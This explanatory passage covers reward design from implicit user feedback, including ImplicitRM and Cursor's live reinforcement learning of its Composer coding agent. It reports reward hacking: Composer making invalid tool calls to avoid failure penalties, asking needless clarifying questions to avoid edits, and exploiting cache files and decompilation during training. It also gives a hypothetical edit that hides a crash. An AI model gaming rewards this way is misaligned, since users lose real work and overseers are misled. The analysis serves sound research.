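where x is the conversation up to the answer and o is the user's next message. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.50 to 0.05, that word earns ln 0.1 = −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the probabilities should barely change and the model should learn little from it.

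The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five test scores they report. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%.

The smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult mathematics and programming questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The four models gained only 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval, which is better evidence than a model's preferences because it checks automatically whether a model followed its instructions.

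The method can still apply one person's wishes to everyone. If a user responds to a recipe by asking for a vegan one, training on that request would make the model less likely to write the original recipe, although nothing was wrong with it.

### Silence is not disapproval

These methods get no signal from a user who reads the answer and leaves. Developers can record other behaviour, such as whether the user copied the answer, but most satisfied users don't copy anything. If developers counted every uncopied answer as a failure, as Meta did with answers that got no heart, they would treat those users as dissatisfied.

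Suppose people ask a chatbot for help with a complaint to their landlord. Answer A is a letter they can paste into an email, and answer B explains what to say on the phone. B satisfies more people but gives them little reason to copy it.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 60% | 90% |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 50% | 10% |
| Score if silence counts as negative | 30% | 9% |
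| Silent users who were satisfied | 43% | 89% |

A reward model trained on copying would rank A far above B. This reverses the correct order because satisfied users are more likely to copy A than B, a problem called selection bias. If a fifth of satisfied users copied each answer and the rest stayed silent, the scores would be 12% for A and 18% for B, which are too low but in the right order.

A designer who knew these reaction rates could correct each score by dividing it by its rate, much as importance weighting does for rarely tried options. Dividing 30% by 0.5 and 9% by 0.1 gives the true figures, 60% and 90%. But the logs record only who copied, so the designer has to estimate the rates.

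### ImplicitRM: four groups of users

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for this problem. It divides users into four groups:

- satisfied and inclined to react, who copy the answer
- dissatisfied but inclined to react, who would have copied a better answer
- satisfied but not inclined to react
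- dissatisfied and not inclined to react

Only the first group is visible in the logs. ImplicitRM trains one model to predict the probability r that a user is satisfied with an answer, and another to predict the probability t that the user is inclined to react. If a user stays silent, the probability that they were satisfied is

q = r(1 − t) / (1 − rt)

For answer A, r = 0.6 and t = 0.5 give q = 0.43. For answer B, r = 0.9 and t = 0.1 give q = 0.89. If the user copied the answer, q is 1. Training adjusts r to reduce

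loss = −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

so each silent user counts partly as satisfied and partly as dissatisfied. A matching loss trains t. After each update, the program recalculates q from the new estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, so on average it equals the loss they would get from knowing whether each user was satisfied. The proof assumes that the probabilities of belonging to each group are correct. The method also assumes that a user's satisfaction and inclination to react are independent, given the request and the answer, and that everyone who copies an answer likes it. The researchers acknowledge that accidental clicks would break the last assumption.

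The group probabilities must be correct, which is hard to achieve because ImplicitRM calculates them from the r and t that it is trying to learn. Copying data can determine only the product rt. For answer A, 30% of users would copy if r = 0.6 and t = 0.5, or if r = 0.3 and t = 1. With the second pair, q is 0 for every silent user, so the average stays at 30% and training does not change it.

The formulas also treat r and t symmetrically. For answer B, the method could estimate that 10% of users were satisfied and 90% were inclined to react, which would fit the data as well as the true values. Patterns across many answers might help separate the two, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A sample of users who also gave explicit ratings would provide more direct evidence.

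### Results with simulated silence

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings, which they used to simulate reactions and silence. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average rating.

| Dataset | Silence counted as negative | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
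| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer counting silence as negative feedback, a change several earlier methods also make. This mattered most when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simple approach was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers drew a reaction, and about 0.10 when 90% did.

The simulation does not test the problem in the landlord example. The chance of a reaction depended only on whether the answer was good, so all good answers were equally likely to get one. In that case, counting silence as negative makes scores too low but should not reverse their order. Some of the gain in R² may therefore come from correcting the overall level of the scores.

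Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots for safety. With ImplicitRM, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 84% when silence was counted as negative feedback and 91% with the best earlier method. Correcting only the overall level of the scores would not change which answers training favours, so the improvement suggests that ImplicitRM also ranked some answers better.

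But the simulated users reacted only to safe answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with malware is more likely to copy the answer if it works, and ImplicitRM would count the copying as satisfaction.

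## Cursor's coding assistant: kept edits and clarifying questions

A coding assistant changes the user's files directly, so its developers can check later whether the changes are still there. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses this kind of evidence to retrain its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions with it. Chatbot developers have less evidence of this kind because their logs rarely show what happened to an answer after someone copied it.

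Composer is an agent that handles a request such as "fix the login bug" by making a series of tool calls, which are commands to read or edit a file, search the code or run a program. It can also ask the user a question. Cursor has disclosed two faults in its reward for these choices.

### From users' reactions to a new model in five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor releases a version of Composer, records how users respond to it, and converts their responses into rewards. Each round uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate. Cursor then updates the model and tests the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' work. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases the new version.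 A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day.

Because of this speed, the data come from the same version of the model that Cursor is training, or very nearly. MILABOT and Alexa's skill router learned from an older policy's choices and had to reweight them, but here the weights would all be close to 1. Jackson and colleagues still describe the signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data. They add that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

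Cursor still does much of Composer's training in simulation. The simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer almost exactly, but it can't reproduce the programmer as accurately, and a simulated user carries the same risk as the simulated callers that earlier researchers relied on. Live training avoids this risk by using real people.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three results:

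| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but they are hard to interpret. Cursor did not publish the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If 70% of edits persisted before and the change is relative, the new figure would be 71.6%. Users may also have complained less because they waited less, rather than because the code was better.

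The first measure can also rise when the assistant gets worse. Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits made for easy requests and 40% of those made for hard ones. If Composer edits every time, 65% of its edits persist. If it stops attempting the hard requests, that figure rises to 90%, but the share of all requests that end in a kept edit falls from 65% to 45%. Cursor doesn't say whether it counts persistence per edit or per request.

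### What a kept edit leaves out

Cursor uses a similar measure, the Keep Rate, to compare versions of the software around the model. It is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's files after fixed intervals. It has an advantage over a thumbs-up because keeping bad code has consequences for the user.

But people can keep code without having read it. Cursor's figures, reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse*, show that the share of users who let agents commit changes (save them to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in about a month. Unchecked code will tend to stay, so a kept edit becomes weaker evidence of approval as this habit spreads.

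Early approval also does not show how well the code will work over time. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which the people running the projects accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written by Anthropic's Claude Code, but points out that this leaves open whether quality declines as such changes accumulate over months. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for many faults to appear.

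The feedback also comes from only some users. Cursor says in *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) that the records it could use for training came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that restricts the use of people's code. Programmers with confidential code have more reason to turn this setting on, so their preferences are probably underrepresented. Collecting the records also created a security risk. An attacker copied some of them, and a small number contained passwords or access keys that Cursor had failed to remove.

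### Broken tool calls

Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, for example by requesting a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data, so they never earned a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward for failing.

This can happen without the model planning to cheat. Training lowers the probability of failed attempts, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the probability of other actions rises. Broken calls were never recorded as failures, so nothing lowered their probability again.

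Suppose, as an invented example, that Composer gets 60 easy requests and succeeds at 90% of them, and gets 40 hard requests and succeeds at 20%. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, the average reward is 0.24. If Composer instead makes a broken call on every hard request and Cursor discards those cases, the recorded average rises to 0.80, but the number of successes falls from 62 to 54.

MILABOT's team took a similar risk by excluding conversations that users had not scored. To remedy its own problem, Cursor kept the broken calls in the data and counted them as negative examples.

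A penalty on the final result is imprecise, though, because one bad call among hundreds barely affects whether the task succeeds. Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake for a later model, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). The method resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues', but it uses a hint, such as a list of the available tools, instead of a user's complaint, and corrects only the turn with the mistake.

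### Questions as a way out of risky edits

The second fault was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It therefore learned to avoid a bad score by asking a question when an edit looked risky. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward.

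Cursor gave no formula, but a simple example shows how such a reward goes wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit that succeeds, −1 for an edit that fails, and 0 for a question. An edit with probability p of success then has an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model will ask a question on every such task, even if the answer would not help.

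The reward could instead wait for the final result and subtract a cost of 0.2 for the question. If the user's answer raises the probability of success from p to q, asking earns 2q − 1 − 0.2. That beats 2p − 1 only when

q − p > 0.1

so asking pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. (The Cambridge rule for confirming a misheard word has the same form.) The table applies both rewards to three requests.

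| Request | Success without asking | Success after asking | Question earns 0 | Final result minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "add a login page" | 40% | 85% | Ask | Ask |
| Clear but very hard bug | 30% | 30% | Ask | Edit |
| Usual meaning likely, but not certain | 70% | 95% | Edit | Ask |

The first reward leads the assistant to ask a pointless question about the hard bug. It also leads the assistant to skip a useful question in the last row, because an edit with a 70% chance of success already scores better than no edit.

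In this illustration, the model would still edit whenever it had a better than even chance of success. Cursor's fault was worse, since Jackson and colleagues say the incentive never reversed. They attribute this to a quirk in the reward that they don't explain. A reward that penalised bad edits but gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, because no edit could score better than a question.

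Scoring the final result still requires the designer to choose a penalty for each question, just as designers of telephone systems had to choose a penalty per turn. Some users will also leave without answering. If the training program discards those sessions because they have no result, the model can again keep likely failures out of the data by asking questions.

### When doing nothing should earn zero

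Cursor deliberately gives a reward of 0 for inaction in another product. Tab, its autocomplete, predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained it on live users. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The average reward for showing a suggestion with probability p of acceptance is

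0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so Tab should stay silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

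A score of zero is reasonable here when the assistant suggests nothing, because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a needless question loses time and still needs the fix.

### How others reward clarification

A clarifying question can safely earn a reward of 0 if the conversation continues and later turns count toward the total. Jeremy Curuksu, an Amazon researcher, used such a reward in *Policy optimization to align the fidelity and efficiency of reasoning agents* (2024). His simulated assistant had to work out which of six things a user wanted, such as a pizza or a dessert. It earned 5 for the right choice, lost 5 for a wrong one, and got 0 for falling back on a request for clarification. It also gained 5 for asking for relevant details, lost 5 for asking for irrelevant ones, and lost 1 on every turn.

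To simplify, suppose that each part of the reward has equal weight, the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, and its second attempt always succeeds. A correct first guess earns 5 − 1 = 4. A wrong guess followed by a right one earns −6 + 4 = −2, so guessing first earns 6p − 2 on average. Asking first and then choosing correctly earns −1 + 4 = 3. The assistant should therefore ask only when p is below 5/6, or about 83%. Each additional question loses another point, so the assistant can't avoid penalties by repeatedly asking questions, as Composer did.

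In the first 5,000 of 30,000 training dialogues, the assistant succeeded 68% of the time and took more than four steps in successful dialogues. In the last 5,000, it succeeded 99% of the time and averaged between 1.0 and 2.3 steps, depending on what the user wanted. It also learned to combine two questions. While checking which kind of food the user wanted, it could ask about pickup or delivery, which it needed to know in either case.

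These figures show that the reward works in a very small simulated setting. The simulated users had only five ways of expressing each wish, so the assistant could learn which of 30 sentences were ambiguous. The early dialogues are also a low baseline, because the assistant was still exploring. In a second experiment, the simulated user also learned to choose sentences that raised the shared reward. Success reached 100%, but some of that improvement came from the user's choice of sentences.

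A reward can also depend on the quality of the question itself. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 25,000 synthetic dialogues in which users made ambiguous requests for hotels, trains and similar services. The reward had two parts, neither of which depended on completing the task. The first checked that the model wrote out its reasoning and then a question in the required format. For the second, a larger model judged whether the question was relevant, clear, specific and likely to move the task forward.

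| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 25.63% | 8.12 |
| Imitating good dialogues | 28.78% | 7.32 |
| Learning from pairs of good and bad dialogues | 45.73% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% | 5.82 |

The trained model completed far more tasks in fewer turns, so it wasn't simply asking more questions. However, reinforcement learning did no better than learning from pairs of dialogues, given the margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training dialogues, judged the questions and simulated the users, so other users might respond less well to the questions it rated highly.

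The format score also gives full marks only to replies that contain a question. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions and could encourage reward hacking in other settings. That would repeat Composer's fault with a stronger incentive, because a needless question could earn a positive score instead of 0.

Other designs try to measure what a question achieves. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains a program to ask questions when several AI agents work together, gives 1 if a question settles the matter, −1 if another question is needed, and 0 for not asking. It adds a penalty for frequent questions and a reward for the final outcome. For programming requests, *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete tasks to estimate which kinds of missing information affect success most. It then rewards questions that ask for such information and that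 users can answer. For example, a user who reports a crash can usually say what they clicked but may not know which function failed.

### Several interpretations in one reply

A system can sometimes avoid asking a clarifying question by answering every plausible reading of the request. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to do this, with up to five answers per request. In one of their examples, a user asks a database what experience the best-paid job requires. The database lists both minimum and preferred years, so the model writes one query for each, plus a third for both, and labels each query with its interpretation.

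The training data list one correct answer for a clear request and several for an ambiguous one, and the reward is calculated differently in each case. For an ambiguous request, the reward is recall, the share of the correct answers that the model found, so giving one of two correct answers earns 0.5 and giving both earns 1. For a clear request, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, so the right answer alone earns 1 and adding one unnecessary alternative reduces this to 0.5.

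On ambiguous database requests, the model found every correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the best model trained to imitate correct answers. On clear requests, 74.7% of its answers were correct, about the same as with imitation training.

The method was less successful at recognising clear questions about short stories and articles. The model found the right answer to 90.9% of them, but only 40.7% of all the answers it gave were correct, almost the same as before training. This may be partly because Saparina and Lapata trained it on three ambiguous examples for every clear one and did not penalise extra wrong answers to ambiguous questions. They argue that when safety matters, giving too many interpretations is better than silently choosing a wrong one.

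Saparina and Lapata also compared their method with one that asks a clarifying question first. Their method's answers were closer in meaning to the correct ones, with a similarity score of 83.0 against 75.1. But the two methods used different language models, so this is weak evidence that listing interpretations is better than asking. They recommend asking when a request has very many possible meanings, and see advantages in it when the stakes are high.

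Clarifying questions are also useful when an edit is large. Users can compare two short database queries at a glance, but the median task in CursorBench changes 181 lines of code, and the median request is only 390 characters long, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Reviewing three versions of such a change would take a user much longer than answering a question.

Tests of these methods need to cover both kinds of mistake. Cursor has separate tests for how Composer handles ambiguous requests and for whether it edits code when the user only wanted an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a benchmark that penalises an agent for asking too much and for failing to ask when it should. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat earlier ones or ask for information already in the request. It also flags asking too many questions for the improvement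 they bring.

### Do live users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because a mistake can enter at any step between the user's reaction and the reward. But they argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed. In simulation, a model that exploits a flaw in the reward simply gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

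This is plausible for failures that users notice and dislike, such as a request that ends in a broken tool call and visibly changes nothing, but Cursor's two examples are poor evidence for it. Cursor found the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it does not say how it found the broken calls. In both cases, the events most likely to annoy users did not affect the reward, so their annoyance could not correct the model through training.

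Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but the two hacks occurred because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Users may also like the fault, as test users liked the flattery in ChatGPT's update. Or they may fail to notice it in time, as happened to shoppers using Liang and colleagues' misleading chatbot. In both cases, more feedback from these users strengthens the bad behaviour.

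Programmers have a better chance of noticing, because they can see whether the code runs. But an edit can hide a problem instead of solving it. If a program crashes when a file is missing, an assistant can change the program to ignore the missing file. The error message disappears, the user keeps the edit, and the assistant gets a positive reward. The user may find out weeks later that the program has been skipping data.

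Simulated training also has more safeguards than the argument suggests, and Cursor has found several problems in it without involving users. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from existing programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools that use AI agents. During Composer 2's training, Cursor noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal as its only tool, and added rewards to discourage such habits.

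Cursor could test its claim by checking whether complaints rose before its own monitoring revealed the drop in editing. It has not published that comparison.

The answer may change as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and users to judge the finished result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. Users who test the result would be more likely to notice that an edit had only hidden a problem, but users would see less of how the agent produced it.
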